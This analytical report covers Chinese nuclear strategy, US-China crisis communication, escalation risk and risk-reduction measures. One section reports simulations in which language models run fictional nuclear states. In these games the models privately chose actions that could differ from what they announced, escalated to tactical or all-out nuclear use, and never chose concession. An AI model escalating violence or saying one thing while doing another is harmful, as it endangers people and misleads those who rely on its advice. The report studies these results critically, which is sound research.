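Many of the Chinese experts Zhao describes believe that Putin's nuclear signals restrained the West over Ukraine. Some also argue that a larger Chinese arsenal would discourage the United States from trying to block China's rise.

No NATO country sent its army to fight Russia, which is good evidence that a nuclear-armed state can deter direct intervention. Western governments still imposed severe sanctions.

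Zhao Huasheng of Fudan University, one of China's leading Russia specialists, takes a less favourable view of nuclear threats in a 2023 article, which The Diplomat's *The Nuclear Shadows of the Russia-Ukraine War* summarises. He agrees that Russia has relied on nuclear deterrence since the start of the war. But he thinks Washington believed that Russia "would not dare" to use the weapons and so kept increasing its support for Ukraine, from artillery to tanks, cluster munitions and fighter jets. In his account, Moscow might then feel it had to revive the fear of nuclear war, and each side would keep raising the pressure to break the stalemate.

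Both readings of Ukraine may be partly right. Fear of escalation could have delayed each new weapon without preventing its delivery. In that case, Russia gained time, but its threats lost force whenever it failed to carry them out. China could face the same problem in a long confrontation over Taiwan.

### The American overtures of 2026

Zhao found that Chinese policy experts often credit displays of military power when other countries become more accommodating. The events of 2026 could support this view. Trump adopted Xi's phrase "constructive strategic stability", and in November he joined Xi and Putin in announcing a dialogue on nuclear risks. Colby called arms control talks with China "realistic", according to Defense Daily's *Colby*. The Pentagon's new defence strategy did not mention Taiwan, and Roque's *Pentagon policy head faces Senate questions over NDS* reports that Roger Wicker,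 the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, criticised the omission at a hearing.

The timing fits, but China's missiles are only one possible cause. The White House account of the May summit concentrated on trade, which suggests that Trump wanted commercial deals. He had also wanted China to join nuclear talks, but China would hardly need to be strong to receive that offer. If fear of Chinese missiles were driving American policy, the first concessions would probably be on military questions. But in the same months, the administration was seeking money for Golden Dome and preparing new tactical options.

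Other countries' attitudes may be shifting in China's favour for reasons that also have little to do with its arsenal. Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* argues that China now risks less international criticism for its buildup, partly because the United States has used coercion and abandoned some international rules. If more small and middle powers see Chinese military strength as a useful counterweight, they may object to it less. Beijing could easily attribute this shift to respect for its missiles, even if it came from resentment of Washington.

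Accommodating China because of its arsenal would also hurt the United States. Zhao points out that North Korea and Russia, like China, want Washington to accept peaceful coexistence and overlook their conduct. If China seemed to win those concessions through a nuclear buildup, its example would encourage the other two to try the same method. An American president therefore has a reason to deny China political concessions even while taking its nuclear weapons seriously.

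### The stability-instability paradox

American officials have a further reason to resist. According to the stability-instability paradox, two secure nuclear arsenals can make smaller wars more likely, because either side may feel safer using conventional force if neither dares to start a nuclear war. Suppose China wanted to seize a small island held by Taiwan. While its arsenal was vulnerable, its leaders might have feared that Washington would threaten a nuclear strike. With a secure arsenal, they might dismiss that threat and invade.

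This is why many Americans fear that a secure nuclear deterrent would make China more aggressive. Kadlec told Congress that China was building "a strategic shield" behind which the PLA could attack its neighbours, particularly Taiwan. Some American allies share this fear. Japan, which has territorial disputes with China, has consistently opposed the United States accepting mutual vulnerability.

Li Bin replies in the Brookings essay that the United States uses the paradox as "an additional reason" to reject mutual vulnerability. He thinks that China's nuclear growth helps keep the relationship stable, but that Americans see it as a threat because they are used to nuclear superiority. Most Chinese experts go further and attribute the American position almost entirely to a desire for hegemony.

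They can also point to a double standard. Zhao observes that Washington considers its own option of using nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan stabilising but a limited Chinese nuclear threat destabilising. The United States has planned for decades to destroy other countries' nuclear forces, yet worries that China might acquire the same ability. Americans justify the difference by arguing that they would be defending Taiwan against aggression, but Chinese officials regard Taiwan as part of China and American intervention as the aggression.

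The Chinese reply is persuasive about American inconsistency, but it does not answer the prediction that a secure China would use force more readily. Chinese strategists expect growing conventional strength to make nuclear threats less necessary in a fight over Taiwan, which would alarm an American planner. Zhao thinks China has not recognised the tension between asking for nuclear stability and using military pressure to change the territorial status quo. Assurances about conventional force would address American fears more directly than another promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

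The paradox is a problem for China's leaders too, because if secure arsenals make a conventional war safer for China, they also make it safer for the United States. Colby's denial defence depends on this possibility, since American forces would have to sink an invasion fleet without causing a nuclear war. But the Chinese leadership's theory requires Washington to believe that such a fight could easily turn nuclear. More Chinese warheads would make nuclear war worse for the United States, but they could also lead American officers to believe that neither government would let the fighting turn nuclear.

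### How each side misreads the other

American and Chinese officials both tend to regard their own weapons as defensive. Kadlec presents Golden Dome as protection against coercion, and Chinese leaders describe their missiles similarly. Each government treats the other's preparations as evidence of hostile intent. When Washington says it must deter China and Russia together, some Chinese experts privately call this a pretext for abandoning nuclear stability with China. They see the Chinese and Russian arsenals as separate responses to American coercion, so they find it hard to believe that Americans fear facing both.

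The dispute over the THAAD radar in South Korea followed the same pattern in 2016. Chinese technical experts were worried about China's deterrent, but their American counterparts generally dismissed the concern. Chinese officials took this as proof that Washington was hiding its real purpose, while American officials thought Beijing was exaggerating to damage the alliance with South Korea. The experts from the two countries have never jointly examined where their calculations differed.

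Secrecy makes misreading more likely. In 2020 Xi signed a decree tightening confidentiality over military matters, including exchanges with foreign forces. Many Chinese scholars now have to go through a lengthy official approval process to meet foreigners. These rules are meant to strengthen deterrence by keeping enemies uncertain about China's forces and plans. But Beijing also wants Washington to understand that it seeks peaceful coexistence, which satellite images of silos cannot show. Zhao finds that secrecy has given the more extreme American estimates greater influence.

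Worst-case planning weakens any remaining reassurance. Zhao writes that almost all Chinese experts dismiss American self-restraint and support for arms control as political manoeuvres. American officials often attribute Chinese fears to the Communist Party's insecurity at home, which they believe they did not cause and cannot fix, so they see little point in offering reassurance. If Washington cut spending on Golden Dome, for example, Chinese planners might suspect a trick, and American critics might call the cut a concession to Chinese paranoia.

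Such suspicions could have immediate consequences in a crisis. Colby warned in Omaha that one side might mistake a military move for preparation for a total attack and respond on a much larger scale than the other expected, according to The Morung Express' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*. Washington could misread a Chinese missile alert this way, even if Beijing meant it to encourage caution.

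### Chinese doubts

Open Chinese criticism of the official assumption is rare. Zhao Huasheng's article comes closest among recent academic writing, though its subject is Russia. Much of it reviews the Russian argument over a proposal by Sergei Karaganov, a prominent Russian political scientist, to use nuclear weapons first against a NATO member such as Poland. Zhao Huasheng takes the many Russian objections seriously. He compares Russia to a frog in heating water that could jump out of the pot and into the fire, and concludes that nobody has ever tested the theory of escalating to de-escalate and that doing so might produce only more escalation.

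Zhao Huasheng sees political value in nuclear weapons, calling them Russia's ultimate "trump card", and he blames the United States and NATO for the danger. But his argument gives reason to doubt that fear leads to accommodation. In his account, the American government knew the risks and kept going because any nuclear use would probably not harm its own territory. China's new missiles can reach the American homeland, so Washington might be more careful with China. The missiles would also give China's leaders more confidence in threats that one of their own experts considers untested.

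The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*, an official doctrinal text, also gives reason for doubt. It admits that nuclear threats become less credible when both sides can retaliate, which is the condition China is trying to secure. Some Chinese internet users more bluntly question the claim that Chinese strength reassures other countries. Zhao quotes their half-joking summary of Chinese foreign policy, in which a country shelves its territorial disputes while it is poor and remembers its historical rights once it is rich.

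## Whether escalation can be kept under control

A larger Chinese arsenal can restrain Washington safely only if both governments can stop a confrontation before it turns nuclear. PLA planners believe this is possible if China acts early and controls each step deliberately. Past crises partly support this view, since the two governments have avoided fighting when they had days to think. In a war they would have less time, and the fighting would damage the forces and communications they would need to end it.

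### The embassy bombing, the collision and the balloon

On 8 May 1999, Beijing time, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. Washington called it a targeting error, but Chinese leaders believed it was deliberate. On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan Island, where China detained its crew of 24. In early 2023, a Chinese balloon crossed the United States before an American fighter shot it down on 4 February. Washington said the balloon was used for spying, while Beijing said it was for weather research.

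| | Embassy bombing, 1999 | Aircraft collision, 2001 | Balloon, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Chinese response | Protest on the same day | Meeting with the US ambassador after 12 hours | Public statement of regret within 24 hours |
| Main Chinese voice | Foreign ministry | Foreign ministry | Foreign ministry, then defence ministry |
| Calls from Washington | Jiang Zemin took Bill Clinton's call after six days | George W. Bush reportedly failed to reach Jiang | The defence minister refused a call |

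In the first two crises, Beijing did not present a clear position until the third day. Wu Xinbo (2008), in *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States*, attributes the slow start in 2001 partly to the collision happening on a weekend, when China's leaders were out of the capital planting trees. Such a delay does little harm in a diplomatic dispute, but PLA writers want China to seize the initiative at once, and its political leaders have rarely decided that fast.

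The foreign ministry handled most of the communication in all three crises. Wu Xinbo thinks this helped in 2001 because it kept a purely military view from driving the negotiations. But the diplomats depended on the PLA for their facts. Paul Godwin, a specialist on the Chinese military, describes an example in *Chinese National Security Decisionmaking Under Stress* (Scobell and Wortzel, 2005). When a Chinese fighter came within 30 feet of an American plane in December 2000, Washington complained to the foreign ministry, which seemed to know little about what the pilots were doing.

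After the collision, the surviving Chinese pilot reported that the fighters had been flying 400 metres from the EP-3. Godwin considers this untenable, and the American investigation found that the other fighter had twice come within ten feet of the plane before hitting it. Wu Xinbo notes that Beijing stopped pressing its version once negotiations began, which raised doubts about the PLA's information. By then, the false report had helped commit China's leaders to a public demand that the United States accept full responsibility, which was hard to abandon.

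Poor coordination between the PLA and China's diplomats still appeared to be a problem when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. When reporters asked about the balloon, a foreign ministry spokeswoman replied that she "was not an expert in the matter", according to Good Morning America. USIP's *Beijing and the Balloon* suggests that the PLA and the diplomats had not shared information. The Atlantic Council argues that Xi's control of the PLA rules out deliberate sabotage of his diplomacy, but that the incident exposed the limits of the national security commission he created to improve coordination.

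### Why Beijing did not answer the phone

Clinton tried to reach Jiang by hotline on 9 May 1999, but the Chinese side declined. The next day Jiang spoke to Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, over the Beijing-Moscow hotline (Los Angeles Times, 1999). The equipment worked, so the delay in speaking to Clinton was deliberate.

In 2001 Bush publicly demanded the return of the crew and the plane, and Jiang responded by hardening China's terms. Wu Xinbo believes that a private approach to Jiang would have made a great difference. However, The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* quotes a recollection that Bush tried 12 times to get through. If some of those attempts came before his public demand, the private approach was not available.

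Hours after the balloon fell in 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China's defence ministry refused, saying Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) describes the hotline as a procedure for requesting a call, under a 2008 agreement that gives the other side 48 hours or more to respond. Political channels stayed open, and Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official, spoke to the US secretary of state about the balloon.

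*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) traces China's reluctance to talk to the United States in a crisis partly to how China makes decisions. Officials do not want to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days, and a junior official who spoke sooner might face charges of foreign influence. Chinese leaders also suspect that hotlines encourage the United States to take risks, as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed.

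China has taken American calls when it feared an American attack. In late 2020 and again in January 2021, General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called General Li Zuocheng to assure him that the United States was not about to strike. *A Crisis in Communication* (Chen 2023) reports that the January call lasted more than an hour. These calls suggest that Beijing might also answer if nuclear war seemed possible. But no one had died before either call, China had not been publicly humiliated, and Li had only to listen to a reassurance.

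### What the past crises support

The best historical evidence that escalation can be controlled is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, the only one of these episodes in which both sides used military threats on purpose. China fired missiles into waters near Taiwanese ports, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. According to Wu Xinbo, Beijing announced the dates and locations of its exercises in advance and privately told Washington how far they would go. Washington told Beijing that the carriers would stay out of the strait. Each side could therefore show its resolve without leaving the other to guess what it would do next.

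In 2001 both governments also limited the pressure they put on each other. The White House withdrew three destroyers that the Pentagon had moved towards Hainan and rejected a proposal to send a carrier group. Beijing banned student protests like those that had damaged the American embassy in 1999. It also reduced its demands to an apology, and then accepted the words "very sorry".

This record supports the belief that crises can be controlled better than it supports PLA advice on how to control them. In 2001 Bush took the kind of firm early action that some PLA writers recommend, which made China less willing to compromise. The crisis eased after American officials began expressing regret.

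Godwin sees signs of the PLA idea that a crisis is also an opportunity. He argues that in both 1999 and 2001 Beijing drew out the negotiations to win concessions while taking care not to rupture relations. That strategy requires time. Frank Miller and Andrew Scobell, in the same collection, find Beijing skilled at handling crises it creates, usually capable in those it expects, and "at sea" in those that surprise it. An accident or a false warning during a war would be a crisis of the last kind.

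### Removals of senior officers

Xi's removal of senior officers may have made the system more fragile, though there is little public evidence of how it affects crisis decisions. Kamphausen's volume describes how Xi had already concentrated military authority in himself. With so few members left on the Central Military Commission, he would need fewer people to agree and could probably decide faster.

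He would also hear fewer independent opinions. Acting or newly promoted commanders have good reason to refer decisions upwards and avoid reporting their own units' mistakes. If a collision like the one in 2001 happened again, a nervous commander might be even less likely to question a pilot's convenient account.

The removals have also disrupted contacts with foreign militaries. Li Zuocheng took Milley's calls as chief of the PLA's joint staff. Xi has since removed Liu Zhenli, who later held the same job. An American general trying to repeat Milley's calls might not know whom to ask for, or whether that person had access to Xi.

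### How a conventional war could look like disarmament

Even leaders who talk to each other may lose control of a war if conventional attacks threaten nuclear weapons. Specialists call this problem entanglement. It arises when nuclear and conventional forces share bases, sensors or communications, so an attack on one endangers the other. The best-known study of how this could affect China is *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), in which the American political scientist Caitlin Talmadge asks whether an American campaign with purely conventional aims could drive Beijing to use nuclear weapons.

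Submarine warfare could make escalation hard to control. China could use its conventionally armed submarines to blockade Taiwan or attack American ships, and the US Navy would hunt them. In *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, a version of the argument republished by Al Majalla, Talmadge points out that this hunt would also endanger China's nuclear-armed submarines, because both kinds use the same transmitters on shore. If American missiles destroyed those transmitters to isolate the attack submarines, Beijing would also lose contact with its nuclear-armed ones and might not know whether they had survived.

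A similar problem exists on land. American forces would want to destroy the conventional missiles threatening their ships and bases, but the Rocket Force, which operates those missiles, also operates nuclear ones. To reach the launchers, American aircraft might first attack air defences and command posts that help protect the nuclear force. Although each attack would have an ordinary military purpose, together they would resemble the start of an attempt to destroy China's nuclear force.

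The DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If 100 of China's 300 DF-26 launchers held nuclear missiles, and American forces destroyed 60 launchers without knowing which were which, they would destroy 20 nuclear missiles on average. That is only about 3 percent of China's 620 warheads, but Chinese commanders would see the United States destroying nuclear launchers and would not know when it intended to stop.

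Talmadge (2018) argues that Chinese leaders who had lost some of their nuclear weapons in a war with the United States could reasonably fear a nuclear strike on the rest. Wartime suspicion would make the losses look worse. They might then see limited nuclear use as their least bad option, despite China's no-first-use pledge, because it could shock Washington into stopping. Talmadge concluded that a US-China war was more likely to go nuclear than most policymakers and analysts thought.

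Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific during the 2001 collision, put those odds "somewhere between nil and zero" in a reply published by Arcanum. He expected a campaign fought mainly at sea, without an immediate all-out assault on the Chinese mainland. His objection is fair, since Talmadge's argument depends on how widely the United States attacks. But if missiles launched from the mainland were sinking American ships, a president would face strong pressure to destroy the launchers.

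### Wu Riqiang's assessment

Wu Riqiang disagrees with Talmadge, although Wu's own modelling found that Chinese retaliation was far from assured. In the 2022 paper *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, Wu examines three ways a conventional war could turn nuclear by accident and judges the risk "extremely low".

The most familiar path to nuclear escalation is "use it or lose it", in which China fires its nuclear weapons because it expects to lose them. Wu argues that China would not face this pressure, because American forces would hit nuclear weapons only by mistake while attacking other targets, and most of the force would survive.

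In the second case, a unit launches by accident or without permission, perhaps after losing contact with Beijing. Wu considers this unlikely because China keeps tight central control of its weapons. The leadership would also probably still have some emergency way to reach its forces.

In the third, American leaders, fearing that China was about to use nuclear weapons, might try to destroy those weapons first. Wu thinks that China's ability to retaliate, though limited, would help discourage such an attack.

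This is consistent with Wu's earlier modelling because a deliberate nuclear first strike would target every weapon the attacker could find, while accidental conventional damage would affect only some of them. But during a war, Chinese leaders might not be able to tell which they were facing. If they mistook the conventional losses for preparation for a nuclear strike, they would care less about how many weapons had survived so far than about how many would survive that strike.

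Talmadge and Wu agree that an American conventional campaign could unintentionally damage China's nuclear forces. They disagree about whether China's leaders would respond to the actual damage or to what they feared it meant. Wu's argument is stronger for a short war at sea, in which losses would be small and Beijing could keep track of them. Talmadge's argument becomes stronger as a war lengthens and American attacks reach command posts and radars, because China's leaders would then know less and have more to fear.

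Both studies predate most of what is now known about the buildup. Hundreds of new silos make it much harder to disarm China by accident. But a larger DF-26 force gives the United States more targets that might be nuclear-armed, and a move towards launch on warning would make any attack on Chinese radars and satellites more dangerous.

### War games

War games test choices that analyses of military forces have to assume. A team led by researchers at CSIS (2024) adapted an existing game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to include nuclear weapons and ran it 15 times. The players acted as operational commanders who could recommend nuclear use or a negotiated settlement. They gave their own views, not government policy.

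In the 15 games CSIS ran, the teams playing China felt the greatest pressure to use nuclear weapons when their invasion was failing and defeat seemed to threaten the Communist Party's rule. Three games ended in nuclear catastrophe. The better outcomes depended on offering China a way to stop without humiliation, and neither side could win a total victory. CSIS did not set out to measure how likely nuclear use is, and it played down political factors in the game, so three in 15 is not an estimate of the real risk.

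In another game, the team playing China struck Guam with two large nuclear weapons, one on the air base and one on the naval base. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that this surprised the American team. The Chinese team had tried to warn them by firing conventional missiles from submarines that normally carry nuclear ones, and at least one missile flew over Guam. The Americans shot the missiles down but did not realize how close their opponents were to using nuclear weapons. An enemy could misread the nuclear signals described in PLA manuals in the same way.

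In these games, China used nuclear weapons deliberately, to rescue a losing campaign or remove an American base. Talmadge and Wu mainly studied accidental escalation, and even if that is unlikely, China could still choose to use nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan. Defense Priorities' *Why a Taiwan conflict could go nuclear* warns that battlefield setbacks could make China more willing to use them, even if it had not intended to before the war.

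The war games are useful for finding situations in which sensible people choose to use nuclear weapons, such as a failing invasion with no acceptable way out. They still cannot show what Xi would do, because players risk neither their lives nor their political system, and an American expert's idea of a desperate Chinese leader may be wrong.

### Frontier AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also put AI models in charge of fictional nuclear-armed states. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three large language models play 21 crisis games against each other and against copies of themselves. Some games had a fixed deadline. The two states were rival superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War.

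On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at once. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not see that it was unintended.

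| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Reached at least the threat of a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7 percent is a single case. Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the program made an already extreme choice worse. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

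GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its opponents had come to predict restraint and failed to predict the change. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested a wider set of eight American and Chinese models on single decisions. It used 151 scenarios in many variations and repeated every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its behaviour.

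Almost all of these answers were threats. A version of Gemini chose actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. At that rate, a model making 16 independent decisions, about the length of Payne's average game, would use nuclear weapons at least once in roughly 26 percent of games. Payne's models used them in a far larger share of games, so repeated decisions alone are unlikely to explain the difference. The presence of an opponent and the need to win probably matter too.

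The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three chose them more often when the prompt described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

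These experiments show how particular models respond to particular instructions. The results matter if a military uses similar models to draft options or assess an enemy, although developers have since released newer models that may behave differently. The experiments cannot show how a government would behave, because a model does not risk losing a country or have generals to consult. Much of what it learned about nuclear crises also comes from the same strategic theories that researchers then find in the model's answers.

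In the most direct comparison with people, Lamparth and colleagues gave AI models and national security experts the same US-China crisis, without nuclear options. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive and could not adjust properly to different kinds of opponent. A planner who used them to predict the decisions of Chinese or American leaders would probably overestimate escalation.

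### Which Chinese worries about AI the evidence supports

Among Chinese authors' concerns, the fear of faster decisions has the best support. During the 1999 and 2001 crises, Beijing needed days to agree on a position and correct early mistakes. AI that shortened a military confrontation to hours would remove the time that made those crises manageable. Payne found that a model giving advice may itself become more extreme as a deadline approaches. Neither finding shows how China's nuclear warning system would perform, because that system is built for much faster decisions than China's diplomacy is.

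The evidence also supports the fear that machine advice would be unreliable. An officer who consulted a model once in a crisis would not know whether it would give the same answer a minute later. Asking several times would reveal some of the inconsistency, but a consistent answer could still be wrong.

The evidence for fearing accidents caused by autonomous weapons is more mixed. The 2001 collision shows that one operator's error can create a crisis between governments, but also that governments can contain such an accident. A collision between drones might be easier to settle if neither side lost a pilot or held a crew. The accidents in Payne's games show how an unintended move can make a crisis worse, but Payne programmed them in, so they do not show how often real systems would fail.

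The warning about "infinite escalation" between autonomous weapons remains conjecture, as does the prediction that AI will find enough Chinese missiles and submarines to make leaders fear losing them. That prediction depends on sensors and tactics that no language model experiment tests. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) identifies surveillance and command systems as ways military AI could increase nuclear risk, but this is not evidence that governments will use AI in those ways.

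These simulations also do not test whether commanders would trust AI too much. In Payne's games the models made the decisions themselves, and in the benchmark nobody had to accept or reject their advice. A better test would give experienced officers a mistaken AI warning during a simulated Taiwan crisis and measure how often they overruled it, with and without a deadline.

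## Whether China pursues nuclear risk reduction

Governments can prepare for a nuclear crisis by agreeing in peacetime on confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps, such as notifications, hotlines and regular talks, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. China has accepted some and refused or suspended others, while its arsenal has roughly tripled since 2020.

| Date | Measure | What China did | Limits |
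|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 onwards | No first use | Pledged it unilaterally | Other governments cannot verify it |
| Early 1990s | Visits by American nuclear scientists | Hosted them | No return visit to the Nevada test site |
| 2009 | Launch notification agreement with Russia | Accepted | Covers only the two countries |
| 2009 onwards | Hague Code of Conduct on missile launches | Stayed outside, despite Western lobbying | Gives no regular notice to its members |
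| January 2022 | Five-power statement against nuclear war | Accepted | A statement of principle |
| November 2023 | Arms control talks with the United States | Accepted | One meeting |
| July 2024 | Further talks with the United States | Suspended | Blamed arms sales to Taiwan |
| July 2024 | Treaty on mutual no first use | Proposed | No negotiations |
| September 2024 | Notice of a Pacific missile test | Told five countries | Less than 24 hours ahead |
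| By February 2026 | Seismic stations closer to its test site | Refused, according to Washington | |
| July 2026 | Notice of a Pacific missile test | Told the United States and others | A few hours ahead for Washington |
| November 2026 | Nuclear risk dialogue with Russia and the United States | Accepted | No timetable |

### No first use as a treaty

On 8 December 2026, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning repeated the no-first-use pledge. According to Xinhua, she also repeated China's unconditional promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none.

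In July 2024 China proposed negotiating a treaty on mutual no first use with France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the other four nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty would require little of China, which already claims to follow a no-first-use policy. The United States would have to give up the option of using nuclear weapons first, which it has kept for defending its allies.

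Such a treaty could still reduce the pressure to fire first in a crisis if each side believed the other would keep its word. That trust would be hard to establish because a missile ready to retaliate looks the same as one ready to strike first. For decades China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so observers had a chance of seeing launch preparations. Missiles kept ready in silos give much less warning. A treaty that required warheads to stay in storage would be more reassuring than a promise, but it would rule out launch on warning.

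### Notice of missile tests

China's 2009 agreement with Russia sets a standard of 24 hours' notice before a missile launch, according to *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific* (Liang, 2026). China has not joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement in which 145 countries promise to announce their launches in advance.

China decided case by case whom to tell, and when, about its two recent missile tests across the Pacific. Rodgers, Lin and Li (2026) compare the notices in *China’s SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification*. In September 2024, China gave the United States, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and France less than a day's warning, and all five publicly criticised how it handled the matter. In July 2026, it told Australia about 23 hours before the launch but told the United States and Japan only a few hours before. A State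 Department official complained to The Washington Times (2026) that the notice contained no details of the test.

Rodgers and colleagues say the Hague Code requires at least 24 hours' notice of a launch, but Liang reports that the code sets no such deadline, although its members have privately recommended one. On 11 August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice, including the general class of missile, the launch window and area, and the direction of flight. Washington wants a regular arrangement that also covers space launches, according to WNYC's *China test-launches a ballistic missile in the South Pacific*.

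Even a few hours' notice was an improvement on China's usual practice. Most of its long-range tests fly towards western China, often without any announcement. But the uneven timing in July suggests a political choice, because China told Australia 23 hours ahead and could have told the United States then too. Beijing may have wanted to give American ships and aircraft less time to get into position to watch the test, but Australia is an American ally and would presumably have passed the warning on.

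### Whether openness helps an attacker

Chinese specialists object to transparency because it could help the stronger side find targets. This made sense when China relied on hiding the size of a small force, but a few uncounted warheads hardly matter in an arsenal of 620. China still has good reason to hide which silos hold missiles and where its mobile launchers are.

The objection is weaker for other kinds of information. Rodgers and colleagues point out that China has never formally said how many nuclear weapons it plans to build. Declaring a ceiling of 1,000 warheads would not reveal where any of them were, though it might help Washington decide how many interceptors to buy. Beijing may also have no ceiling to declare, if Zhao is right that its leaders are deciding step by step. Giving a day's notice of a test would reveal even less that an attacker could use in wartime.

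### Seat belts for speeders

Beijing regards many American patrols near China as provocations, and fears that safety rules would encourage more of them. Freeman and McFarland's *Seatbelts for Speeders* takes its title from this suspicion. More broadly, China's leadership hopes that fear of war will make Washington more careful, and safeguards weaken that fear by reducing the danger.

Suppose the United States flies 1,000 patrols a year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a deadly clash, for an average of one clash every ten years. A safeguard that halved this chance would backfire, making clashes more frequent, only if the United States more than doubled its patrols. That seems unlikely, since patrols are limited by budgets and the supply of aircraft as well as by fear of a collision.

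However, a Chinese official who objects to the patrols themselves could reasonably prefer a few dangerous patrols to many safe ones. Washington wants the safeguards to make the patrols less likely to cause a war, while Beijing wants the patrols to stop.

China has not always followed the seat belt argument. In 2014 it agreed with the United States on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air. The argument also barely applies to nuclear accidents or missile tests, because announcing a launch would not encourage anyone to fly closer to the Chinese coast.

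At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Xi called for "crisis communication and prevention mechanisms" to keep friction from escalating, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). He also asked the three countries to communicate in advance on sensitive issues and not to challenge one another's red lines. If "prevention" means that the United States should stop the patrols, Xi was asking more for limits on behavior that could cause a crisis than for ways to reduce the harm from one.

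### Cuts by the larger arsenals first

China's established position is that the countries with the largest arsenals must make deep cuts before it joins disarmament talks. The Chinese news site Guancha repeats the official description of three-way talks at this stage as "unfair, unreasonable and infeasible".

There is a strong argument that proportional reductions would weaken China's ability to retaliate. The United States has a stockpile of about 3,700 warheads, six times China's. If both countries cut their stockpiles by half, the United States would have about 1,850 and China about 310. The ratio would be the same, but China would have fewer warheads left after a first strike, and they would face the same number of American interceptors.

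China's smaller arsenal is a poor argument against notifications and hotlines, which do not limit anyone's weapons. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, when the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. China has a launch notification agreement with Russia, whose arsenal is far larger.

### Political relations first

Chinese officials also say that nuclear talks cannot progress until the political relationship improves. On 17 July 2024, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China would hold off on another round of arms control talks. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang 2024) describes this as confirmation that Beijing had rejected an American offer to follow up the 6 November 2023 meeting. The ministry said American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" and that the responsibility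 lay entirely with Washington, according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024).

The arms sales may not fully explain why China suspended the talks. In January 2024, a White House official was already urging Beijing to respond to "some of our more substantive ideas on risk reduction", according to AFP's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (Kulacki, 2024) suggests that Chinese leaders may also have been reacting to the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks.

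Nuclear contacts increased when relations improved in 2026, as would be expected if bad relations were the main obstacle. But better relations have not so far produced firmer rules. In July, between Xi's two friendly meetings with Trump in Beijing and Washington, China gave the United States only a few hours' notice of its missile test.

Washington has also broken off nuclear talks for political reasons. It ended a strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, as the Arms Control Association notes. The two governments had met three times for the dialogue under Biden.

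### Li Bin's history of the dialogues

American organisers often complain that their Chinese counterparts show too little initiative. Li Bin replies in the Brookings essay that China has more reason to complain, because Washington repeatedly obstructed the exchanges.

In the early 1990s China invited American nuclear scientists to its weapons laboratory and test site and showed them the facilities. The United States had indicated that it would receive Chinese scientists at the Nevada Test Site in return, but then refused. Li writes that Chinese organisers have worried ever since that the United States would block other reciprocal arrangements.

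Chinese and American weapons laboratories began an official exchange programme in the mid-1990s. In 1999 a congressional inquiry, the Cox Report, accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The programme stopped, and Chinese nuclear scientists found it harder to get American visas. Scientists from both countries tried to revive the exchanges under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Li says these efforts failed because the American side would not acknowledge that the earlier programme had been "mutually beneficial".

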